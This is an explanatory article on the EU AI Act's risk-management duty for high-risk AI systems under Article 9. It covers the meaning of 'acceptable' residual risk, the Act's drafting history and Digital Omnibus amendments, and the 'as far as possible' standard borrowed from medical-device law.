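# Acceptable risk and risk management for high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

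## High-risk AI systems and how the AI Act regulates them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its most demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to steer a surgical robot. Article 9 requires anyone who wants to sell such a system in the EU to first identify its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy and non-discrimination, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure or formula for acceptable risk, and scholars have offered quite different answers since the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021.

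The duty falls on the provider, which is the company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system in its work is the deployer, which the 2021 proposal called the "user". A software firm that sells a credit-scoring system is a provider, and the bank that buys it is a deployer. A bank that builds a system and uses it under its own name is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the current text of both definitions in Article 3.

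### The four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act prohibits, of which the Commission counts nine. They include social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The provider of a general image generator breaks this newest ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, so some risk may remain even at this level.

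High-risk systems form the second tier, and providers may sell them only if the systems meet a list of requirements. The third tier carries transparency duties, under which people must be told when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a picture that a machine made or altered. The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026), an Italian news report, covers the Commission's guidelines on these duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. All other systems, the great majority, carry almost no obligations under the Act beyond a general one to support the AI literacy of staff. The tiers can overlap. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants must meet the high-risk requirements and also disclose that it is a machine.

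The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter, with duties that depend on a model's capabilities.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. These laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods. The relevant law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. Software that examines tissue samples for signs of cancer would be another, since it is itself a product under the regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices.

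The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a legal reference page, reproduces it in full. The list includes systems that filter job applications and systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The typical harm differs between the two annexes. A faulty surgical system injures a patient, and product-safety law has dealt with that kind of harm for decades. Under Annex III, the harm is more like that of a faulty CV sorter that wrongly rejects an applicant, perhaps because of sex or ethnic origin, and the applicant may never find out.

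A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider can argue this if the system performs only a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepares for a human assessment. For example, a tool that only converts CVs to a common layout might qualify for this exemption, but one that profiles applicants is always high-risk. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database.

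The Commission can add uses to Annex III or remove them. When it does, it must weigh criteria that include the extent of possible harm, whether people can opt out, and the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" of the system. It is disputed whether benefits also count when a provider decides whether an Annex III system is safe enough.

### Risk, hazard, harm and residual risk

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and the severity of that harm. It does not define hazard, harm or residual risk, so readers have to take those definitions from safety engineering.

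In an electric kettle, the boiling water is the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and a scald is the harm. The risk depends on how likely a scald is and how bad it would be. A locking lid makes a scald less likely, and a smaller tank makes it less severe. The risk that remains after the manufacturer has fitted both is the residual risk, which people accept when they buy kettles. In a credit-scoring system, the hazard might be a pattern in old lending data that puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage, and the harm might be that the bank wrongly refuses someone a loan.

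The definition of risk does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Engineers often multiply them, so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury that takes ten days to heal equals a one-in-ten-thousand chance of one that takes a hundred. The definition also provides no unit for the severity of discrimination.

### The product-safety model

The Act takes its method from EU product law. Recital 46, one of the numbered statements of reasons that precede the articles, links the Act to the New Legislative Framework, the common scheme under which the EU regulates goods from toys to medical devices. According to *Recital 46* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the high-risk requirements are meant to ensure that systems on the EU market do not pose "unacceptable risks" to important public interests.

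Under this scheme the legislator writes general requirements and leaves the technical detail to others. For high-risk AI, Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for harmonised standards, technical documents that turn the requirements into things an engineer can do and test. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of such a standard, a system that meets it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it fulfils the legal requirements the standard covers. Most of these standards are still missing for AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, counts one published standard, on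 quality management.

The next step is conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a system meets the requirements. If the system passes, the provider affixes the CE marking, which is also used on products such as kettles, and may sell the system throughout the EU. Market surveillance authorities in each member state then monitor systems on sale and can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. The Commission's AI Office does this work instead for some systems, mainly those that a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

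In seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself before sale. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Even these do not need one if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or, where those are lacking, common specifications set by the Commission. The company that profits from selling a CV-sorting system is therefore the first to judge whether the system's remaining risk is acceptable, and may well be the only one to do so before the sale.

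Annex I products follow the conformity assessment procedure in the relevant product law. This usually involves a notified body, because the need for an outside assessment is one of the conditions that make the system high-risk. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The manufacturer can still do this when the product contains high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

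### Two aims

Article 1 commits the Act to trustworthy AI (in the Commission's usage, AI that is lawful, ethical and robust), a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. Provisions throughout the rest of the text aim to keep the burden on companies proportionate. Recital 46 confines the high-risk class to systems with "a significant harmful impact", partly to limit restrictions on trade. Article 17 lets smaller providers run simpler quality management systems, provided they still meet the level of protection the Act requires.

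The acceptability threshold, the highest level of residual risk at which a provider may place a system on the market, determines the balance between the two aims. Lowering it gives patients, applicants and borrowers more protection but places a greater burden on providers, who must add further safeguards.

### The timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, while other regulators mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The law took three years to negotiate. According to the chronology at europeansources.info, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The two reached a compromise in December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June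 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, with most duties to follow in stages.

The high-risk duties were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. Neither date held. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. In its recitals the European Union blames late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The main dates are now these:

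| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most of the Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The added prohibition on intimate images and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as CV sorting and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products, such as surgical AI |

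As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 9 yet. A system that is on the market before the relevant date stays exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers all units of the same type and model if at least one was on sale before that date. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also changed the high-risk class, mainly for products. A component now counts as having a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The wording of the list in Annex III did not change, but its entry on critical infrastructure uses the term "safety component", so the narrower definition applies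 there too. It may take time to settle which systems are high-risk. The Act had given the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) went out for comment only in May.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission can limit specific duties, including those in Article 9, where the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 9.

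## What Article 9 requires and how its wording changed

The ten paragraphs of Article 9 set out the procedure a provider must follow. The European Commission's online edition of the Act has the current text on its *Article 9* page.

For example, a software firm might develop a program that reads job applicants' CVs and ranks the applicants, and sell it to employers, who use the ranking to decide whom to interview. The firm would be the provider and each employer would be a deployer.

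### A continuous process in four steps

Under paragraph 1, the provider must establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. "System" here means the firm's internal procedures, which set out who looks for risks, how often, and who signs off the result. Paragraph 2 requires a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the AI system's whole lifecycle, with regular review and updating. A single assessment before launch would not be enough, because one of the steps uses data from systems already on sale. The Act sets no interval between reviews.

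The firm first identifies and analyses the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. It might find that its training data come from years in which employers hired mostly men, or that the program misreads foreign qualifications. The program might also mark down career gaps, which hurts parents and people who have been ill. CVs contain personal data, so a leak would threaten privacy.

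The Act defines neither "known" nor "reasonably foreseeable". Newspapers have reported for years on hiring software that puts women at a disadvantage, so a provider could hardly call that risk unknown just because its own staff had never looked for it. A foreseeable risk is presumably one that has not yet caused harm but that someone could predict. "Reasonably" limits how hard the provider has to look, but the Act does not specify how much effort is enough.

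In the second step, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks under both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". In safety engineering, estimating a risk means working out how likely and how severe the harm is, and evaluating it means deciding whether that is acceptable. Recital 65 explains misuse as use outside the instructions that one can expect from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a recruiter with four hundred applications may read only the top twenty, even if the instructions say to read them all, or an employer may use a program built for warehouse jobs to rank managers.

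The third step covers other risks found through the monitoring after sale that Article 72 requires. For example, data from employers might show that older applicants rank lower because their CVs use layouts the program parses poorly. The firm would then have to evaluate that risk too.

Finally, the provider adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures to address the risks it identified in the first step. That step covers only intended use, while the second covers misuse and the third covers risks discovered later. On a literal reading, the firm must estimate the risk that recruiters ignore most of the list but need not address it. Paragraph 5 supports a wider reading, because it requires the provider to reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which includes all the steps. Recital 65 also calls for measures against foreseeable misuse. A recital cannot override an article,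 but courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, so the wider reading is probably right.

Under Recital 65, addressing misuse should not require "specific additional training for the high-risk AI system", though the recital encourages providers to consider such training. The phrase could refer to retraining the model or to training the people who use it.

### Risks within the provider's reach

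Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. The firm has to deal with bias in its ranking, but not with an employer who advertises vacancies only where men will see them, since no change to the program would help.

Read literally, the restriction could let providers ignore the risks that are hardest to reduce. If the firm found no reasonable way to stop the program from misjudging CVs that applicants had translated by machine, that risk would fall outside Article 9 and would not count in the judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That fits badly with the aim in Recital 46 of keeping systems with unacceptable risks off the market. The problem is smaller if "eliminated" includes leaving out the function that causes the harm, for example by having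 the program set machine-translated CVs aside for a person to read. How much smaller depends on how much effort "reasonably" requires of the provider.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how the Act's requirements interact, with a view to minimising risks while finding "an appropriate balance" in carrying them out. For example, the firm may need to know the ethnicity of the people in its test data to check whether its ranking disadvantages an ethnic group, but holding that information creates a privacy risk. The Omnibus moved the rule on this case from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Providers may process such data in exceptional cases if synthetic or anonymised data will not do, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended.

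### Two judgements of acceptability

Paragraph 5 requires the risk management measures to be such that "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard", and also the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The firm therefore has to judge the residual risk from each hazard (the male-dominated training data, the treatment of career gaps, the misread qualifications, the stored CVs) and then the residual risk of the system as a whole.

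The results can differ. Each disadvantage that remains after the firm adjusts the program may be slight. But a woman who trained abroad and took two years off to raise a child faces three of them at once, and together they may keep her off every shortlist. The overall judgement should account for this, but Article 9 contains no method for adding up risks, and it is not obvious how to add a chance of discrimination to a chance of a data leak.

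If either judgement is negative, the provider must take further measures. If no measure is enough, the provider is not allowed to sell the system, because a system that fails a requirement of Article 9 cannot pass the conformity assessment.

The threshold also affects how much effort and expense the other requirements for high-risk systems demand, because Article 8 requires providers to take the risk management system into account when they comply with them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) pointed this out in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, writing about the three drafts then under negotiation, and the final Act keeps the link in Article 8. The amount of risk a provider may leave therefore partly determines how accurate a ranking has to be, or how closely a person has to oversee it.

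### The order of measures

The second part of paragraph 5 ranks the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must then add mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

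For the ranking program, design measures might include training on more balanced data and removing career gaps from the factors that lower a score. As a control, the firm could have the program require a recruiter to open an application before rejecting it, or raise an alert when men and women reach the shortlist at very different rates. In the instructions, the firm would state which kinds of jobs it tested the program on and where the program performs poorly. The provider must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. A small business with no personnel department may need a simpler warning than a recruitment agency.

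The paragraph is unclear about how its two parts relate. On one reading, they are separate duties, so a provider must take every technically feasible design step even after the risk has become acceptable. On the other, the provider may stop once the risk is acceptable, and the list only determines which measures it tries first. The wording slightly supports the first reading, because it requires providers to "ensure" the reduction as part of identifying the right measures.

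### Testing, and people who need particular attention

Paragraphs 6 to 8 require the provider to test the system, both to find the right measures and to ensure that the system performs consistently and complies with the other high-risk requirements. The provider can test at any time during development but must do so before sale. It may also test in real-world conditions, in this case with actual applicants, under the rules in Article 60.

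The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The firm might compare how often equally qualified men and women reach the top of the list. Its threshold would be the largest gap it allows and how sure it must be that the true gap is no larger. Setting the metric and threshold in advance stops the firm from looking at the results first and then picking whichever measure makes the program look fair. However, the provider still chooses the metric, and Article 9 does not connect the test threshold to the acceptability threshold. A program could pass the firm's test on men and women and still carry an unacceptable risk that the test did not cover, such as bias against disabled applicants.

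Under paragraph 9, providers must consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups. If employers use the ranking for apprenticeships, many applicants will be 16 or 17 and have almost nothing on their CVs.

Paragraph 10 lets providers that already have risk management duties under other EU laws combine the two sets of procedures. This matters more to the maker of a surgical robot than to the ranking firm. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how to combine them for the products in Section A of Annex I.

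### Four versions of the text

The final text combines parts of the Commission's proposal with changes from the Council and the Parliament. Fraser and Bello y Villarino showed that much of the proposal's language came from the EU's medical devices regulation. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, shows the Parliament's amendments beside the Commission's original wording.

| Point | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
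|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | "known and foreseeable" | "known and foreseeable", and "most likely to occur" | "known and the reasonably foreseeable" | "known and the reasonably foreseeable" |
| Foreseeable misuse | Separate step of estimation and evaluation | Step deleted | Part of the first step | Separate step, as in 2021 |
| Limit to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce | None | Yes | None | Yes, from the Council |
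| Measures to adopt | "suitable" | "suitable" | "appropriate and targeted" | "appropriate and targeted" |
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Weighing of benefits | None | None | In the paragraph on testing | None |
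| Experts and outside stakeholders | None | None | "when relevant", in the article | "when relevant", in Recital 65 only |
| Informing deployers of the residual risks judged acceptable | Yes | No | Yes, with the reasoning | No |
| Groups that need attention | Children | People under 18 | Vulnerable groups or children | People under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups |

The best-known change replaced "as far as possible", which critics had attacked as unworkable, with "as far as technically feasible". The Council kept the original phrase, but the Parliament changed it, and the final Act follows the Parliament. Scholars disagree on whether the new wording allows a provider to consider cost.

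The Council introduced the limit now in paragraph 3, attaching it to the paragraph on identifying risks and adopting measures. The final Act broadened it to all risks "referred to in this Article", which include the residual risks in paragraph 5.

The Parliament's most direct statement on acceptability would have required providers to ensure that residual risk was "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The negotiators removed "reasonably" and kept the rest. Article 9 now uses the word three times, to describe the risks and misuse a provider should foresee and the risks it can reduce. EU institutions negotiate final texts in private, so the reason for the removal is unclear. The negotiators may have rejected a standard of reasonableness or thought that the word added nothing.

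The Parliament also wanted providers to use testing for "weighing any such measures against the potential benefits and intended goals of the system". This would have allowed the ranking firm to consider whether a safeguard made the program much less useful to employers. The clause did not mention the firm's own costs, and it applied to choosing measures, not to judging whether risk was acceptable, which a different paragraph covered. The final Act has no such clause.

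A third proposal would have required providers to involve experts and external stakeholders, where relevant, when reducing risks through design. For the ranking program, these might have been trade unions or groups that represent disabled people. This requirement was moved to Recital 65 almost word for word. The recital also states that the provider should document and explain its choices. Neither point is binding in the recital.

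The final text also dropped a duty that both the Commission and the Parliament had supported, though this change drew less notice. The 2021 proposal would have required the provider to tell the user which residual risks it had judged acceptable, and the Parliament would have added the "reasoned judgements" behind them. The final Article 9 refers only to the information that Article 13 requires. According to Recital 65, the instructions should describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. An employer who buys the ranking program should therefore learn when it may go wrong, but Article 9 does not require the firm to explain why it found the remaining risk acceptable.

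The narrow cross-reference in paragraph 2 was new in the final text. The Parliament's draft had merged intended use and foreseeable misuse into point (a), and its clause on measures referred to risks identified under points (a) and (b), so it covered misuse. The final Act moved misuse back into point (b), but its clause on measures refers only to point (a).

The provision on acceptability is Article 9(4) in older literature on the drafts but Article 9(5) in the Act, because the Council's limit became a separate paragraph 3 and pushed all later paragraphs up by one. (Paragraph 9 still refers to "paragraphs 1 to 7", although the rules on testing now extend to paragraph 8.) Citations of the Parliament's amendments also vary. In the adopted text on EUR-Lex, the amendments to Article 9 are numbered 261 to 277. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite 261 to 272, which stops just before amendment 273,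 on weighing benefits. The phrase "reasonably judged to be acceptable" is in amendment 268, so citing 273 for it is a mistake. Amendment 269 contains both "as far as technically feasible" and the involvement of stakeholders.

### What the text leaves undefined

The Act does not define "acceptable". Safety engineers usually take their definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards, which describes tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". Under this definition, acceptability would depend on more than what the provider is comfortable with. But the Act does not refer to the guide, and society's values are hard to establish when people disagree, as they do about using software to rank job applicants.

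The phrase "is judged to be acceptable" also leaves open who judges. The provider must judge first, because it has the duty to have a risk management system. It is less clear whether its judgement is decisive. If the requirement is met once the provider has sincerely judged the risk acceptable, an authority could check little more than whether the provider made that judgement. If the risk has to be acceptable in fact, an authority could disagree with the provider and order changes. The Parliament's "reasonably" would have favoured a middle position, in which the authority asks whether a reasonable provider could have reached the same conclusion.

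Official guidance has not yet filled these gaps. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) concern Article 6, not Article 9. Agence Europe's May news brief, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), reported that further guidelines on the obligations for high-risk systems would follow.

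Article 9 does not provide a scale either. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), suggests one in a non-binding guide for companies. The provider first sets a number for its "risk appetite", the level of risk it is willing to accept. It then rates each risk for impact (for example, from 1 to 5) and probability (for example, from 1 to 3) and multiplies the two ratings, so the highest possible score in this example is 15. If a risk scores above the appetite, the provider has to respond, usually with further controls. AESIA describes an appetite of around 3 as low and one of around 12 as high.

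The guide's main example is a program that helps an employer decide whom to promote, a task similar to ranking job applicants. The provider sets its risk appetite at 4. Discriminatory promotion scores 9 (an impact of 3 times a probability of 3), so the provider must address it. A leak of employees' personal data has an impact of 4 and the highest probability, 3, because nothing yet protects the database, so it scores 12. Access controls reduce this to 4, and AESIA accepts that the provider may stop there, even though it could add more controls. That is hard to reconcile with Article 9(5)(a) if the duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible still applies once a risk is acceptable.

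The method gives a provider a usable procedure and makes it write down a threshold before it scores its risks. But "risk appetite" comes from corporate risk management, where a company decides how much of its own money to risk. Here the provider picks the number while the employees bear the risk, and AESIA itself calls the rating of risks "a qualitative and subjective exercise". The outcome depends heavily on the number chosen. In the example, an appetite of 3 would have made the access controls insufficient, while an appetite of 12 would have let the provider sell the program without any.

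## The view that risk must be reduced as far as possible

The standard that the Commission proposed in 2021, reducing risks "as far as possible" (AFAP), can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, a provider must take every measure that makes the system safer, whatever the cost. On a wider reading, a measure is "possible" only if a business could take it and still sell its product at a price someone will pay. The Commission had already insisted on the narrow reading for medical devices, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing about the proposal in 2023, thought its wording supported the same reading for AI. They reject the standard but set out its advantages.

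The arguments for a strict rule still matter under the final Act, because some readers may take "as far as technically feasible" to mean that cost also cannot be considered.

### The case for a strict rule

The firm that sells the CV-ranking program pays for its safeguards, while rejected applicants bear the harm if the safeguards fail. Suppose another round of retraining would cost €200,000 and spare fifty qualified applicants a year from wrongful rejection. The applicants are not the firm's customers, and most of them will never learn why they were rejected. If the firm may weigh its own costs against their interests, it has an incentive to favour itself, and the figures are usually uncertain enough to let it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that commercial providers have this incentive. A duty to reduce risk as far as possible (AFAP) rules out this weighing, so the firm has to retrain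 the program if doing so is possible and makes the ranking fairer.

They also grant that AFAP has symbolic force, since it signals that the regulator "will not tolerate cowboys". It is hard to know how much this changes behaviour, but it probably matters more where nobody outside the company checks a system before sale, as with most Annex III uses.

Another argument is that a software company has no right to decide what a fair chance at a job is worth, which it would have to do to compare €200,000 with fifty wrongful rejections. Voters can remove a legislator who gets this wrong, but they can't vote out a company. Under AFAP, the company's engineers face the more technical question of whether a further measure exists and works.

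However, AFAP spares providers political judgement only when they choose safeguards. The proposal also required the residual risk to be "judged acceptable", as the final Act does. A system with every possible safeguard may still be too dangerous or too unfair to sell, so the provider still needs to make a value judgement when it decides whether to sell it.

### The precautionary principle

The EU often acts against a suspected danger before scientists have established how large it is. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), it may do so only after potentially dangerous effects have been identified and a scientific evaluation has left the risk too uncertain to determine. The authorities then decide whether to act. The Commission calls judging what level of risk is acceptable for society "an eminently political responsibility".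 It also cites case law under which the protection of health takes precedence over economic considerations.

Supporters of AFAP can draw on this in two ways. If acceptable risk is a political matter, a company should not decide it according to its budget. And if a risk is uncertain, a cost–benefit test (which compares what a safety measure costs with the harm it prevents) has little of the information it needs. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, made the second point when it objected to the EU's review of the principle. According to edie's news report *Europe accused of undemocratic revision of the precautionary principle*, the Bureau argues that such a test can find the right level of protection only with "full knowledge of the cost of the damage". The ranking firm does not have that knowledge before launch, because the number of people its program will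 wrongly exclude depends on which employers buy it and how closely their recruiters follow the list.

Six months before the Commission proposed the Act, a European Parliament resolution called for an approach in line with the precautionary principle to be "at the heart of any regulatory framework for AI" (European Parliament, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects*, 2020). It also urged "the utmost precaution" with systems that replace decisions by public authorities, notably in justice and law enforcement. The vote was 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the official record (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020).

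Neither document goes as far as the narrow reading of AFAP. Under the resolution, any law on AI should also respect necessity and proportionality. In its communication, the European Commission states that precautionary measures "must not aim at zero risk" and that authorities should examine costs and benefits, with an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible. Authorities should therefore consider money but give health more weight. The communication mainly concerns the environment and human, animal and plant health, so applying it to discrimination or privacy is an extension.

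A defender of AFAP could answer that these limits bind legislators, not companies. The Commission observes that a society may be willing to pay more to protect something it values highly. Legislators could therefore weigh the costs once and decide that high-risk AI calls for a strict rule, which providers would then follow without weighing costs themselves. This argument is coherent, but it is doubtful that the Commission had made this choice in 2021, since it promised in the memorandum accompanying the proposal to avoid "disproportionately increasing the cost of placing AI solutions on the market".

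### The dispute over medical devices

AFAP was part of EU law long before anyone applied it to AI. A 1993 directive required makers of medical devices to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible", and the directives on active implants and diagnostic tests had similar rules. Manufacturers used the method in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Under its 2007 edition, a manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk in a plan and could stop reducing a risk once it met them. An annex described reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test in which cost plays a limited role.

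The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) reports that a routine review confirmed the standard by a broad majority in October 2010, and that a month later the Commission lodged a formal objection to several harmonised standards, including the European edition of this one.

The result was a new European edition, EN ISO 14971:2012. TEAM-NB's *Position Paper EN ISO 14971:2012* (2013), from the association of the notified bodies that certify devices, explains that the requirements stayed the same and only the annexes on how the standard relates to EU law changed. The annexes now listed seven "content deviations", points on which the standard fell short of the directives, so a manufacturer that followed the standard alone could no longer presume that it had met the law on those points.

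BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), the British edition, contains the list. According to the third deviation, the directives require risk reduction "without there being room for economic considerations", so manufacturers and notified bodies could not use ALARP to bring cost in. Other deviations were just as strict:

- Manufacturers had to reduce even negligible risks.
- They could not apply their own acceptability criteria until they had reduced every risk as far as possible.
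- They could not stop at an "acceptable level" if a further type of measure would still improve safety.

A company that could make an infusion pump any safer by fitting a second pressure sensor would have had to do so, whatever the price. Outside Europe, the 2007 edition continued to apply without these annexes. Spain's AI supervisor now suggests a "risk appetite" method that is close to what the Commission refused to accept for medical devices.

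In April 2013 TEAM-NB announced that its members would ask manufacturers whether they had reduced risks "as much as possible", but did not explain what would count as proof. StarFish Medical's *How to Handle Medical Device Risk Management* (2013), an article from a device design company, mentions "much critical feedback" to the EU about the change. By October 2014 the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group was warning that a strict interpretation left people unsure "where to stop in reducing risk", and that many patients might no longer be able to afford the resulting devices.

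The group also based a legal argument on a recital of the 1993 directive, which had always called for the directive's requirements to be interpreted in light of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". This is hard to reconcile with excluding economic considerations entirely, though the recital does put protection first.

The group proposed that a manufacturer could stop reducing risk once it had met a harmonised standard for that kind of device or, if there was none, another recognised standard. If neither existed, the manufacturer would have to document its own criteria, drawing on historical data, best medical practice and the state of the art. It could also stop when further measures no longer improved safety. The Commission did not accept the paper.

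Twelve of the working group's eighteen members came from manufacturers or their trade associations, and the paper gives no example of a device that the "as far as possible" (AFAP) rule had kept from patients. The paper is good evidence that the people who had to apply the rule did not know what it required, but weak evidence that the rule did harm.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino add that some consultants advised clients to conceal their cost–benefit analyses. They quote a magazine column, *How to Approach Risk Management Under ISO and MDR Updates*, by Anastassova (2020), a regulatory manager at StarFish Medical. She tells manufacturers who want to consider the economic impact of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose" and to keep it out of the risk analysis. "Conceal" is a strong word, since she may only have meant that business planning does not belong in a risk file. But a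 manufacturer that follows her advice still considers cost, and an auditor who reads only the risk file will not see how far cost influenced the design.

### The definition that the proposal left out

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation kept the phrase "as far as possible" and defined it in Annex I to mean as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer may therefore leave out a safety measure that would reduce the benefit to patients by more than it improves their safety. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take an example from ISO's guidance, an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. A weaker current would reduce some of the risks, but below a certain power the device no longer does its job, so the manufacturer does not have to go that low.

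The definition concerns what patients gain and lose, not the manufacturer's expenses. NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR*, a consultancy's blog post, still tells manufacturers to reduce risks "without any economic consideration". ISO's guidance is slightly less strict, treating cost as relevant when a measure would make a device too expensive and therefore unavailable, but not as an excuse for unnecessary risk. This can fit the regulation's wording, since patients get no benefit from a device they cannot have.

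The conflict between the standard and the law has since largely subsided. Van Vroonhoven (2022) writes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that the standard's 2019 edition does not deviate in content from the regulation. Van Vroonhoven, who works for the device maker Philips and had belonged to the 2014 working group, adds that manufacturers can find the end point for AFAP in international standards that give specific technical solutions or in local rules that set limits, which is close to what the group had proposed.

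The AI Act proposal borrowed much of the regulation's language but not this definition. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found no clear reason for the omission and took it to imply the narrow reading, under which a provider must keep reducing risk even when a safeguard makes its system less useful.

The Commission may have had a good reason to leave the definition out. A patient usually receives both the benefit and the risk of a medical device, so the benefit-risk ratio weighs one person's interests against each other. With the ranking program, the employer saves time and the applicants bear the risk. If the firm could refuse a safeguard because it made the program less useful to employers, the employers' convenience would limit the applicants' protection. This is only a guess at the Commission's thinking. The final Act does not contain the definition either.

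### Where "as far as possible" stops

Fraser and Bello y Villarino object that a provider can always take one more measure. The ranking firm could collect more data on foreign qualifications, then test the program on disabled applicants, then pay a second team to look for faults the first had missed. Each step might lower the risk a little. AI systems also behave in ways their developers do not predict, so there will always be more to look for. The firm has to stop at some point, but AFAP does not specify when.

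Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that, in practice, providers have to reduce risk only as far as the "state of the art" allows. When notified bodies assess medical devices, they accept state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risks as far as possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI, because Article 9(3) of the proposal would have required providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including as reflected in harmonised standards.

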